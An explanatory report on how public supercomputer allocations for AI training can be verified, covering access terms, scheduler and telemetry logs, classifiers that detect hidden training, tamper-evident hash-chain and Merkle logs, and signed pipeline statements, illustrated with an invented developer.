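# Workload logs and verifiable training records on public compute clusters

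## Public compute clusters and what a training record is for

A public compute cluster is a supercomputer or data centre that a state or public body pays for and shares with outside users. University groups and companies train AI models on these machines, often free of charge, and accept conditions in return, such as following an approved proposal or making the finished model open to everyone. A training record is any stored evidence of how the training went, such as logs of what ran on the machines, saved copies of the model, fingerprints of the data or signed statements. It lets someone other than the developer check, perhaps years later, whether the developer kept to the conditions. The technical literature calls this party the verifier, which may be the funding body, an auditor or a court's expert.

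### From application to allocation

Britain's most powerful supercomputer, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 chips built for AI work, four to each server, or "node", according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. Developers apply for time on it in GPU-hours. A GPU is a processor that does many multiplications at once, and a GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour.

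UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British state's research funder, offers small awards for newcomers and tests through its Gateway route, described in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Staff review each application lightly, and successful projects get up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, enough to run 64 GPUs for about six and a half days. The government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours over six or twelve months, with applicants reviewing one another's proposals. The largest award could occupy all of Isambard-AI for more than ten days. Startups have had a separate route through a government investment programme, which offers each of them up to 1 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*. Tarre (2026) reported in *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* that one startup,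 Cosine, received 500,000 GPU-hours to train a coding model.

The European Union's counterpart is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a public body that buys supercomputers together with member countries. Its "AI Factories" are sites that combine a supercomputer with support for AI developers. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) promises beginners access within two working days, without competitive selection. The largest industry route in EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* offers up to a year of access for work that needs more than 50,000 GPU-hours. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* reports that the body has awarded about 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects across all its routes since December 2021. With that many projects, a funder can't send an expert to watch each developer, so any record for general use has to take little effort to keep and check.

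An award gives the project an account with a set number of hours. Team members log in remotely and submit jobs. A scheduler program queues the jobs, gives each one some nodes for a limited time, and deducts the hours from the project's account. The scheduler's logs are the most ordinary kind of training record. Dozens of unrelated projects may share the same network and storage at once. The developer never controls the hardware, and the operator normally has no reason to look at what the developer's code is doing.

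The body that awards compute time is often separate from both the developer and the cluster's operator. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) runs Isambard-AI but cannot grant or extend allocations, as its *Applying for Access* explains. Outside bodies such as UKRI and Sovereign AI do that. Because the awarding body sets the conditions and the operator holds the machine's logs, a later check needs both of them as well as the developer.

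### What happens in a training run

A language model consists of a program and a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the program uses to predict the next piece of a text. Training is the search for good weights. It starts with either random weights (training "from scratch") or weights copied from an existing model.

The developer's code then repeats one step, often hundreds of thousands of times. It takes a small portion of the data, a batch, and measures how far off the model's predictions are. For every weight it computes the gradient, meaning the direction and rate at which the error would grow if that weight grew. Then it moves each weight a little the other way. In the simplest version, with weights $\theta_t$ at step $t$, gradient $g_t$ and a step size $\eta$, the update is

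$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t .$$

Most developers of large models use a more elaborate rule, such as the Adam optimizer, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. These averages are the optimizer state, $s_t$. They influence the next update, so a full description of a step has to include them:

$$(\theta_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) = F(\theta_t, s_t, B_t),$$

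where $B_t$ is the batch and $F$ stands for the code with all its settings and random choices. Someone who has the weights and the optimizer state at one point, the code, and the batches that came next can in principle compute what the weights should have been later on. (GPUs do not always round their sums in the same way, which makes this harder than it sounds.) A saved copy of the weights without the optimizer state is enough to use the model but not to retrace the next steps exactly.

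Long runs crash, so developers save checkpoints at intervals, which are copies of the weights, usually with the optimizer state. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes if each weight occupies two bytes. In a common format, the optimizer state and a more precise copy of the weights add 12 bytes per weight, bringing the checkpoint to 98 gigabytes. A hundred checkpoints then fill nearly 10 terabytes, and a developer who needs them only to recover from a crash will want to delete most of them.

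The last training step produces the final weights, but few developers release that exact file. They usually fine-tune the model first, which means a shorter round of training on examples of the behaviour they want. They may do this months later, on rented machines somewhere else. Fine-tuning may change every weight slightly, so the released model can derive from the cluster's output without sharing any files with it.

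### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Most of the stronger records depend on a few tools from cryptography. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces a hash of 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A 98-gigabyte checkpoint also has a 64-character hash, and changing a single weight changes the hash. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

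Suppose a developer publishes the hash of "hello" on Monday and reveals the word on Friday. Anyone can then hash the word and compare. The developer cannot have switched to "Hello", because the hash would no longer match. A hash published this way is called a commitment, and it fixes the content without disclosing it. If the content is short or guessable, though, a reader could discover it early by hashing likely candidates until one matched. The usual remedy is to hash the content together with a long random string and reveal both on Friday. A random seed or the name of a well-known dataset needs this protection, but a checkpoint does not, because nobody will guess it.

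A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer keeps a private key and gives out a matching public key. The signer computes the signature from the private key and the hash of the message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key. If the developer signs Monday's hash, they will find it hard to claim on Friday that somebody else posted it, unless the private key has been stolen.

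These tools only prevent a developer from changing its account of a training run afterwards. A developer can hash and sign a false account as easily as an honest one. A hash also doesn't contain a date. In the example, we know the hash existed on Monday because the developer published it where others saw it. If the developer had kept the hash private, it could have been computed at any time before Friday.

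### What access terms ask for

Public programmes mostly set conditions on what the compute is used for and on making results public. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* for Isambard-AI limit users to the approved project as they described it, bar commercial use, and require users to make their results freely available. Users must also provide information about their software, data and results "as reasonably requested by us to verify your compliance with these terms". This clause comes closest to requiring proof, but users can comply by answering questions, even if they have kept no records against which to check the answers. Bristol also makes no backups of user data, so a developer who wants to keep a checkpoint has to copy it elsewhere.

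The ban on commercial use is in tension with the awards to startups, which exist to build products. UKRI sends successful applicants an offer letter with further terms, and companies on the Sovereign AI route may have their own terms. Bristol's published terms do not explain how to reconcile the ban with these awards. The University of Bristol has stronger disclosure duties under the grant that pays for the machine. Under the university's *Schedule 1*, UKRI can request information on outcomes for seven years after the grant ends and can inspect records to verify spending. These duties do not bind the projects that use the machine.

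EuroHPC JU asks users of its AI Factories to acknowledge the resources in their publications, contribute to dissemination events and submit a report after the allocation. In an earlier call for AI projects, EuroHPC JU (2024) required a final report within three months, with results and feedback on the use of the resources. Groups that failed to deliver it risked losing future awards. Applicants also promised not to use the results for military purposes.

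Individual EuroHPC sites add their own rules. The *Discoverer Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (Kolev, 2026), which covers a machine in Sofia, requires workloads and stored data to match the approved proposal and forbids users to misrepresent their data sources. The operators don't routinely inspect datasets, but they may do so where the law, a contractual audit right or a substantiated security concern calls for it. The time limits are a weak point, because a funder who doubts a late report could find that the job records have already been deleted. Project data must be removed from the system within 30 days of the project's end. Final reports are typically due within six months of the end of the allocation, and the operators may delete the records of individual jobs six months after the project expires.

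Terms in the United States and New Zealand are similar. Harrison's *Terms and conditions of use of Empire AI resources* covers a consortium of research institutions in New York. It limits use to approved project activities and asks for a brief report and one slide, due one month after the allocation ends. Empire AI also makes no backups. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* summarises the terms of a national programme that gives researchers in the United States access to AI computing. The programme expects open results, updates of a few paragraphs after one month and six months, and a three-page report at the end. In New Zealand, REANNZ's *Acceptable Use Policy* also limits use to the approved research project.

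None of the terms from Bristol, Discoverer or Empire AI requires a technical record of training. Users do not have to keep checkpoints, hash datasets, sign logs or record which weights a run started from. The commitments that EuroHPC JU lists for AI Factory users do not include any such requirement either. Discoverer's operators require risk management and documentation for workloads covered by the EU's AI Act, but do not specify what the documents should contain. An individual award letter could require more.

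The gap matters most where a funder has attached conditions to the model itself. Entrants to the EU's Large AI Grand Challenge had to train a model from scratch with at least 30 billion parameters (roughly, weights), according to Slator's *Lingua Custodia, Unbabel, Tilde, Textgain Win EC's Large AI Grand Challenge*. The winners then had to release their models under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their findings, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*. The 2026 Frontier AI Grand Challenge raised the minimum to 400 billion parameters and required open weights, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*. The European Commission has since chosen a consortium named EUROPA to build the model. Anyone who downloads open weights can count them, but a three-page final report cannot establish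 whether they began as random numbers, as training from scratch requires. Disputes over whether models were trained from scratch have arisen in South Korea and Japan.

### Four questions and an invented developer

Suppose that a small company called Larkfield, which does not exist, wins 100,000 GPU-hours on a public cluster. It wants to train a language model with 7 billion weights to translate and summarise official documents in Europe's smaller languages. The main run uses 256 GPUs for about ten days, or some 60,000 GPU-hours. It goes through 500,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 5,000. The remaining 40,000 hours are for trial runs, crashes and small experiments. Three years later a competitor complains to the funding body that Larkfield broke its conditions, and the funding body has to find out. Each condition in the award raises a different question:

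1. Did this run happen as described? Larkfield undertook to start from random weights and to train on the collections of text that it named in its proposal.
2. Is anything missing from the record? Larkfield undertook to report every training run it made with the allocation, and to train on nothing outside its list. In particular it was to leave out the archive of a newspaper publisher that had refused it a licence.
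3. Is this later model the product of that run? Larkfield undertook to publish the resulting model under an open licence, along with any model it later fine-tuned from it.
4. How is that model used now? Larkfield undertook that neither it nor its customers would use the model for military purposes.

A good answer to one of these can leave the others unanswered. Larkfield might hold a flawless record of the main run, with every checkpoint hashed and signed on the day, and still have spent the other 40,000 hours training an undeclared model on the newspaper archive. At the speed of the main run, those hours would be enough to train a model of the same size on two thirds as much text. The record of the main run would be correct but contain no trace of the undeclared model.

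Larkfield may have a reason either to claim or to deny that the later model came from the run. It will want to prove that the model on its website did, to show that it delivered what the public paid for. If it has since begun selling a closed model, it will want to deny that this model came from the run, because a fine-tuned descendant would also have to be open. A verifier needs evidence that can refute both a false claim of descent and a false denial.

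The military condition concerns what happens after training. Larkfield and anyone who downloads the weights under the open licence can copy them to any suitable computer. The model can then translate intercepted messages as readily as planning notices, on machines the cluster's operator has never seen.

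## What a cluster's ordinary logs show

Every public cluster routinely keeps some records of training. Operators need them to charge projects for the hours they use and to find faulty machines, and developers keep their own to see whether a model is still improving. Nobody designed these logs as evidence, so a verifier has to ask who writes each one, who could have changed it, and how much it reveals about the training.

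### The scheduler's accounts

Many supercomputers use a scheduler called Slurm, which writes an entry for every job. SchedMD's manual page for *sacct*, the command that displays these entries, lists more than a hundred fields. They include the user, the project account, the start and end times, the nodes, the working directory and the full command that submitted the job. Other fields record the energy the job consumed and the bytes it read and wrote, although the energy figure is reliable only if no other job shared its nodes.

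If Larkfield typed "sbatch main_run.sh", the logged command names a script without showing what is in it. Slurm can also store the script and the job's software settings, but only at sites that have switched this on. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a stored script can reveal. It describes how Swiss researchers trained an open language model called Apertus on Alps, a public supercomputer that runs Slurm. Their launch scripts set the batch sizes, the size of the training steps and the rules for saving checkpoints. But a script usually calls other programs and data files, which Slurm doesn't copy. The Apertus team also brought its own containers, which are packages that hold a program together with the software it needs. Slurm's entry gives only a container's location.

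Users choose a job's name and command, but Slurm records the times and nodes. By default, only the administrator's account can read or change the log file, though many sites keep the entries in a database instead. SchedMD notes that some fields can change afterwards, including the comment and one of the codes showing whether a job failed. Someone with full control of the database could presumably change the other fields too. A funder who relies on these records is therefore trusting the cluster's administrators, unless the site adds protection that exposes later edits.

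A long training run is rarely a single job, so a verifier also has to know how to read the entries. On Alps, the developers chained their jobs so that when one ran out of time, the next resumed from the last checkpoint. If Slurm requeues a crashed job, the job gets a new submission time. The display command shows only the latest attempt by default, so a verifier who doesn't ask for duplicates could miss the failures.

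For Larkfield, the accounts would at least show that the other 40,000 GPU-hours were used, because they would list every job that Slurm charged to the project, with its size and date. They would not show whether those jobs were failed starts of the declared model or the successful training of an undeclared one.

### How much computation the hours represent

It is tempting to work out from the GPU-hours how much training took place. A common rule puts the arithmetic in a training run at

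$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in use and $D$ is the number of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. To make a prediction, the model does about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Computing the gradients takes about four more.

Upstage's *Solar Open 2*, a South Korean company's description of its language model, gives the figures needed to try the rule. The model has 250 billion weights but uses only about 15 billion of them for any one token. Upstage trained it on about 12 trillion tokens and reports 2 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA B200 chips. The rule gives

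$$6 \times (15 \times 10^{9}) \times (12 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. Two million hours are 7.2 billion seconds, so each GPU averaged about 150 trillion operations per second.

The commonly quoted peak for a B200 is about 2,250 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic usually used in training. If that is right, the rule accounts for only about 7% of the operations the chips could have performed. At 40% of the peak, a good rate for a large run, the chips would perform about $6.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations in the same hours, six times what the rule accounts for. That would be enough to train the same model on 72 trillion tokens, or six such models on 12 trillion tokens each.

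GPU-hours therefore limit how much computation could have been done, but they don't identify the work. A verifier can still use them to refute some claims. Assuming the same peak figure, Solar Open 2's 16-bit arithmetic needed at least about 133,000 GPU-hours, so a scheduler record of 50,000 would show that something was wrong. The limit also depends on the number format. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the peak of an older chip, the A100, as 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. A verifier who doesn't know the format can be off by a factor of two for that reason alone.

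The low figure for Solar Open 2 is no sign that Upstage hid a model. The rule covers one successful pass through the training data at perfect efficiency, and developers do much else with their hours. Runs crash and have to repeat steps, and GPUs wait for data or for each other. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a good deal of other work that the rule leaves out:

- About 60% of the main training mixture was synthetic data, which somebody had to generate.
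- The team tested design choices on smaller models and compared two ways of starting the run on a model with 200 billion weights.
- After the main training, it trained twelve specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and then taught a single model to imitate all of them.
- It copied 5.7 billion weights from its earlier model, Solar Open 1, whose own training is not in the sum.

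Upstage reports the 2 million hours as a single total, so an outsider can't tell which of these activities it includes.

The number of GPU-hours in a training run is only loosely related to the number of operations. Solar Open 1, the subject of one of the South Korean disputes about training from scratch, is an example. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), Upstage had 480 B200s and planned to train on 20 trillion tokens in three months, which is about 1 million GPU-hours. The finished model uses 12 billion weights per token, so the rule gives $1.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about a third more than for Solar Open 2 in half the GPU-hours. The Apertus team's rate of operations per GPU was between those of the two Solar models. Coles and colleagues report 723 tokens per second per GPU for a model with 70 billion weights, or about 300 trillion operations per second, on chips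 a generation older than the B200.

A large gap between a project's allocation and its main runs is also normal. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the next version of the Swiss model, logged production runs account for about 2 million of the some 9 million GPU-hours allocated to the project. The 2 million excludes post-training (everything done to the model after the main run), evaluation, trial runs and idle time. Larkfield's unexplained 40% would look modest by comparison, and a funder who treated every such gap as suspicious would accuse most honest developers.

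A job's size also does not indicate how much it matters. The last training stage of the smaller Apertus 1.5 model, which taught it to follow a charter of values, took two hours on 32 nodes with four GPUs each. That is 256 GPU-hours, which would be hard to notice in an allocation of millions.

### GPU and power readings

Operators can get more detail from telemetry, the readings from a machine's own sensors and counters as it runs. In *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*, Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021) published the monitoring logs of a working research cluster, including processor, GPU and memory use by job, file system logs and physical measurements. On NVIDIA chips, a standard software library reports how busy the GPU is, along with its memory use, temperature, power draw and a few similar quantities.

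These readings take up little storage. Nine counters, read once a second on 256 GPUs for ten days, produce about 2 billion numbers, or 8 gigabytes at four bytes each. That is less than a tenth the size of one of Larkfield's checkpoints. Some clusters' rules allow operators to delete job records after a few months, but deleting these readings on the same schedule would save very little space.

Telemetry can show what kind of work a chip is doing, but it contains no training text or model weights. Training produces a repeating pattern of chip use, because each part of a training step uses the chip differently. Inference, which means using a model only to answer questions, never computes gradients or updates the weights.

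In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested how well such patterns identify jobs on a cooperative cluster. They labelled 3,430 training jobs that used 26 types of neural network, and tested whether a program could identify the type from about a minute of GPU readings. Their best simple method, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), was right 93% of the time when the minute came from the middle of the job and 82% when it came from the start. The lower accuracy at the start may be because different models load and prepare their data in similar ways. The networks were very different, ranging from image classifiers to models of molecules. The experiment doesn't show that anyone can tell apart two language models of the same design, which is a much harder task.

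Recent work has concentrated on the simpler question of whether a GPU is training a model at all. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. The runs included training, some of it deliberately disguised, as well as inference, scientific simulation, video work and cryptocurrency mining. A random forest separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It also wrongly flagged about 3% of the 30-second stretches of other work as training, so a verifier would have to look for a persistent pattern before accusing anyone.

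The classifier was less accurate on disguises it hadn't been trained on. It recognised between 43% and 87% of the training hidden by the hardest of these, whose designers had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Once Rahman and Tajdari added examples of a disguise to its training data, the classifier caught that disguise every time, but a verifier can't count on having examples of the next one. The tests used at most eight GPUs on one node, although the multi-GPU disguises were easier to detect than the single-GPU ones.

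All of this depends on the counter readings being genuine. A developer on a public cluster normally controls only its own programs, while the operator controls the software that reads the chips. This makes verification easier to trust than at a company that owns its data centre, which could forge the readings or replay old ones. The separation is not perfect, though. Coles and colleagues say that the Swiss researchers needed to be able to modify the software stack "down to the driver level", which includes the software the rest of the system uses to communicate with the GPU.

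External sensors do not rely on the counters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, and their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. They then recorded training disguised in four ways. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises without prior examples of the disguise being tested, but only 48–88% under the fourth until they added a rule that targets the moment when the weights update.

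*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a different method, which needs no examples of forbidden work because it learns what permitted work looks like and flags anything else. On one H200, with 23.4 hours of recordings, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds. However, if someone contaminates the reference recording of permitted work, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any alarm. The test also used a very small model, with 168 million weights.

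*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) proposes a way to infer a GPU's activity when neither the GPU nor its host computer can be trusted. The method uses how long chosen operations take and how the GPU's memory responds.

Recognising that a workload is training does not establish how much training took place. A power reading is consistent with many amounts of work, because the energy an operation uses varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings. In the worst case that Kimpson and colleagues calculated for the A100, power measurements alone could not rule out hidden work larger than the machine's declared capacity. The maximum amount of work that could go undetected fell to about 6% of capacity when they allowed the verifier to repeat the declared work and imposed further restrictions.

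These classifiers are most useful to a funder when an award forbids a whole kind of activity. If Larkfield used its allocation to run a translation service for paying customers, a classifier would detect inference where Larkfield had promised training. It would also detect a physics project that was secretly training a language model. But Larkfield admits that it was training models, and the dispute is about which models it trained and on which data. Even a perfect classifier would label all its jobs "training", which would not resolve the complaint.

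### Storage and network logs

Storage logs give more direct information about the data. The operator's systems can record how much each job read and wrote, and the file system holds the names, sizes and dates of the files. For example, Coles and colleagues report that Apertus's training data occupied about 63 terabytes in some 2,800 large files, and that its checkpoints appeared as long, continuous writes.

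Larkfield's main run would leave a similar trace. It saved 100 checkpoints in ten days, so the log should show a burst of about 98 gigabytes every 2.4 hours. A verifier could estimate from the size of the bursts that the model had about 7 billion weights. A second series of similar bursts during the other 40,000 hours would strongly suggest another model of the same size, and Larkfield would find it harder to pass them off as small experiments.

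The names of data files are weaker evidence, because the developer chooses them and can rename or delete the files. The newspaper archive could be stored in a file called "public_documents_07". While the file exists, an administrator might be able to open it if it isn't encrypted. LUMI AI Factory's *FAQ* says that LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, doesn't automatically encrypt stored data but that users can encrypt their own. After the project ends and the file is gone, only its name and size may remain in the logs.

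Network logs record which outside addresses a cluster communicated with, when, and how much data passed. They can be revealing if a developer collects data directly from the web. During the Apertus project, users at CSCS, the Swiss centre that runs Alps, sent so many web requests that the traffic resembled an attack and outside internet providers raised alerts. The requests were partly meant to check whether websites had opted out of such collection. CSCS has since changed its procedures and monitoring.

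If Larkfield had downloaded the archive from the publisher's website to the cluster, the publisher's address might still be in the log. If it had downloaded the archive at its own office and uploaded it from there, the log would contain one more large transfer from Larkfield. Encryption normally hides the contents of such transfers. Copying the traffic between the cluster's machines would take extra equipment called network taps.

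### The developer's experiment tracker

The most detailed record of a training run is usually the developer's own, kept in an experiment tracker such as MLflow or Weights & Biases. This is a program that receives figures from the training code as it runs. Developers use it to plot the model's error step by step and to compare runs. It typically also stores settings such as the step size, and anything the developer chooses to note about the code version and the datasets. It is the only ordinary log likely to name the training data.

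It is also the easiest to falsify. The developer controls which numbers its code sends and what they are called, and can later edit or delete results stored on its own server. If a tracking company holds the data, its servers may provide outside evidence of when the figures arrived, but not of whether they are true.

A verifier can still test the tracker against records that the developer doesn't control. Engineers at CSCS combined progress figures from Apertus's application logs with readings from the machine to find the causes of slowdowns. The same comparison could expose a clumsy forgery. Larkfield's 500,000 steps in ten days average about 1.7 seconds each, and the tracker's timestamps should match that rate. Each crash in the scheduler's records should match a break in the error curve, followed by a return to the last checkpoint. Apertus's training slowed slightly whenever the system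 was saving a checkpoint in the background, so slowdowns in a genuine tracker log should coincide with writes in the storage log.

Someone who invented a run afterwards would have to get all these details right, possibly without ever having seen the machine's logs. This is no obstacle to a developer who did the training and lied only about the data. If Larkfield mixed the newspaper archive into its main run and labelled the mixture "public documents", the scheduler, storage and tracker records would still match.

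## Logs that reveal later changes, and their value as evidence

Cryptographers have known since the 1990s how to build a log that reveals later edits, even those made by an administrator. The method adds little enough overhead to use for every step of a training run. But it protects an entry only after it is written, so it also preserves any false entries a developer makes during the run.

### Five properties of a record

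People who call a log "reliable" may mean any of five things:

- A tamper-resistant log is hard to change. Paper printouts and write-once discs have this property.
- A tamper-evident log may be easy to change, but anyone who checks it can detect the change.
- An authentic log comes from the person or machine that it names as its source.
- An accurate log matches what happened.
- A complete log leaves out nothing relevant.

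Suppose the batch at step 200,000 of Larkfield's main run consists of articles from the forbidden newspaper archive. Larkfield's program writes "step 200,000, data: public_documents_07", signs the entry with Larkfield's key and sends it to a write-once disc in another country. Larkfield publishes the hash the same day. Three years later the disc is intact, the hash matches and the signature is valid. The entry is false even though it is tamper-resistant, tamper-evident and authentic.

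The protection still has some use here. If other evidence shows that the entry is false, Larkfield can't claim to have written something else. Showing that the log is complete requires separate evidence.

### Hash chains and erased keys

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. For each entry $D_j$, the logging program computes a link

$$Y_j = H(Y_{j-1}, D_j),$$

where $H$ is a hash function applied to the previous link and the new entry joined together. Changing entry 5 changes $Y_5$, which changes $Y_6$, and so on to the end. Someone who wrote down the last link on Friday can recompute the chain on Monday and see whether it still comes out the same.

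If nobody wrote down the last link, a chain gives no protection, because an intruder can change entry 5 and recompute all the links after it. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, addressed this in 1998 with a secret key that changes after every entry. Leaving out the encryption, which they added to keep the entries private, the scheme works like this:

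1. Before the log starts, the logging machine chooses a secret key $A_0$ and sends it to a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. For each entry, the logging machine computes the link $Y_j$ and then a tag, $Z_j = \mathrm{MAC}_{A_j}(Y_j)$. A MAC, or message authentication code, is similar to a hash, but only someone with the key can compute it.
3. The logging machine stores the entry, the link and the tag.
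4. It computes the next key, $A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$, and erases the old one.

The logging machine no longer has the earlier keys, and nobody can feasibly recover them by running the hash function backwards. An intruder who takes over the machine after entry 300,000 finds only the key for entry 300,001. With that key they can write whatever they like from then on, but they cannot compute a valid tag for an altered entry 200,000. The trusted machine still has $A_0$, so it can hash that key 200,000 times to get the key for entry 200,000 and find that the tag is wrong.

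The intruder can still delete entries, but not secretly. To cut off the last thousand entries and continue the log from that point, they would need a key that no longer exists. When a log ends normally, the machine writes a closing entry and erases the final key, so a log without a closing entry is suspect.

Schneier and Kelsey designed this scheme for a machine that can be trusted until someone breaks into it. On a public cluster, the operator runs the logging machine and could secretly keep a copy of $A_0$ from the start, then rewrite any entry and compute the correct tags. Whoever controls the trusted machine can do the same, because anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one. If the log is supposed to protect a developer from the operator, the operator must not control either machine. Later schemes use digital signatures instead of MACs, so outsiders can check entries without being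 able to forge them, but a dishonest operator could still keep a copy of the first signing key.

### Merkle trees

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, made the harsher assumption that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest from the first entry. They also wanted checks to be quick. With a hash chain, confirming that one entry belongs to the log means working through every entry after it.

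They used a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. For a log of four entries, the program hashes each entry to get $h_1$ to $h_4$, and then hashes these in pairs:

$$h_{12} = H(h_1, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3, h_4), \qquad R_4 = H(h_{12}, h_{34}).$$

The last hash, $R_4$, is the root. With SHA-256 it is 32 bytes however long the log is. The operator signs it and gives it to the people who may later want to check the log.

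An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. For entry 3, the operator gives the verifier the entry, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The verifier hashes the entry to get $h_3$, computes $H(h_{12}, H(h_3, h_4))$ and compares the result with the signed root, which would not match if the entry were different.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with the same entries as a shorter one. If the log gains two entries, the new root is

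$$R_6 = H(R_4, h_{56}).$$

A verifier who saved $R_4$ asks the operator for $h_{56}$ and checks the equation. If the operator had altered entry 2 after the verifier saved $R_4$, it could not feasibly find a value for $h_{56}$ that satisfies the equation. Crosby and Wallach's main advance was an efficient proof of this kind for any two log lengths, though some pairs need a few more hashes.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. Suppose Larkfield logs two records for each of its 500,000 steps, one naming the batch and one giving the model's error, for a total of a million records. Since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, an inclusion proof needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, besides the record and the signed root. Checking a random record in a hash chain of the same length would take about 500,000 hashes on average, or 16 megabytes. Crosby and Wallach make a similar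 comparison for a log of 80 million events, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes and their prototype's proof took 3 kilobytes.

Their prototype handled 1,750 events per second on a single processor core, and 10,500 when other machines handled the signatures. Larkfield's run would produce little more than one record per second, so keeping the log would take almost no computation. But some records would take far more computation to produce than to log, such as a hash of all 14 gigabytes of weights at every step, or every 1.7 seconds.

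The best-known use of Merkle logs is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for certificates, the signed files that let a browser check that it has reached the genuine website. Google engineers designed it after intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, in 2011 and obtained false ones for Google and other sites. An issuer submits a certificate to several logs and gets back signed promises to include it within a set time, usually a day. Major browsers reject most certificates without these promises, and website owners watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

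Certificate Transparency has a built-in check on accuracy because a website's owner can easily recognise a false certificate for the site. No reader of a training log is as well placed to spot a false entry. The newspaper publisher could search Larkfield's log every day and learn nothing from the entry "public_documents_07".

### Outside witnesses

A Merkle log that never leaves the operator's machines gives no protection against the operator. The operator could change an entry, recompute the tree, sign the new root with the same key and delete the old root, and nobody else would have an earlier root to compare with the new one. Rebuilding a log of a million records would take less than ten minutes at the speed of Crosby and Wallach's prototype.

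The remedy is to anchor the log by sending its root at regular intervals to an outside party, called a witness, who only has to store it with the date. The operator then cannot alter any entry made before the last anchor without contradicting a stored root, but it can still rewrite everything since. Larkfield's run goes through 50,000 steps a day, so a daily anchor would leave up to 50,000 steps open to change, and an hourly one about 2,100. All 240 hourly roots from the ten-day run would fit in 8 kilobytes.

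An operator might also keep two versions of the log and send a different root to each of two witnesses, intending to pick the more convenient version later. Crosby and Wallach propose that the witnesses compare the roots they receive, or that the operator publish each root in one place where everyone sees it. They assume at least one auditor is incorruptible.

Schneier and Kelsey describe how two logging machines can each record the other's latest link in their own log, and public clusters could do the same. If LUMI's log in Finland contained a link from Alps in Switzerland for every hour, an administrator at Alps who rewrote last month's log would need help from someone at LUMI to hide the change.

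Isambard-AI's operators had a simpler plan. In spring 2024, Williams and Alam wrote in *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity* that logs and events from all systems would go to an off-site security centre, which would feed the University of Bristol's security monitoring. One aim was "a reliable audit trail". Administrators would have short-lived access and only the rights they needed. Schneier and Kelsey would probably approve of sending logs off-site, since they say their own scheme is worthwhile only where a machine lacks a fast, reliable connection for sending each entry away immediately.

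An off-site copy protects the log from an intruder who takes over Isambard-AI, but it gives a developer or a funder less protection from the operator. If the university controls both the original and the copy, it could change both, and the plan does not mention outside witnesses. Sending an hourly root to UKRI as well would make most such changes detectable.

### Signed statements about a pipeline

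Software companies use a related tool, the signed statement, to trace where a program came from. The open standard in-toto defines its format. A statement gives a file's name and hash, the type of claim, and the claim itself, such as which source code and tools produced the file. The producer signs the whole statement.

Developers who use Sigstore, a free signing service, don't have to guard a signing key for years. Sigstore checks the developer's identity through an existing account, issues a certificate that lasts only minutes, and records the signature in a public Merkle log. Atlas, a design that researchers at Intel published in 2025, applies such tools to machine learning. It links statements about datasets, training and finished models, and supports some of them with statements signed by the chips.

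Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list six kinds of claim that a statement about a training run should contain. They propose to write these as in-toto statements, sign them through Sigstore and tie them to the hash of the resulting model. For Larkfield the list might look like this:

| Claim | What Larkfield would state | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
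| Data | Names, versions and hashes of the datasets, and how the run sampled them | File sizes in the storage log |
| Code | Training scripts, settings and code version | A job script stored by the scheduler |
| Software environment | Hash of the container and versions of the main libraries | The container itself, if it survives |
| Training settings | Optimizer, step sizes, batch size and random seeds | The stored job script |
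| Hardware | Type of chip and version of its driver | The operator's inventory |
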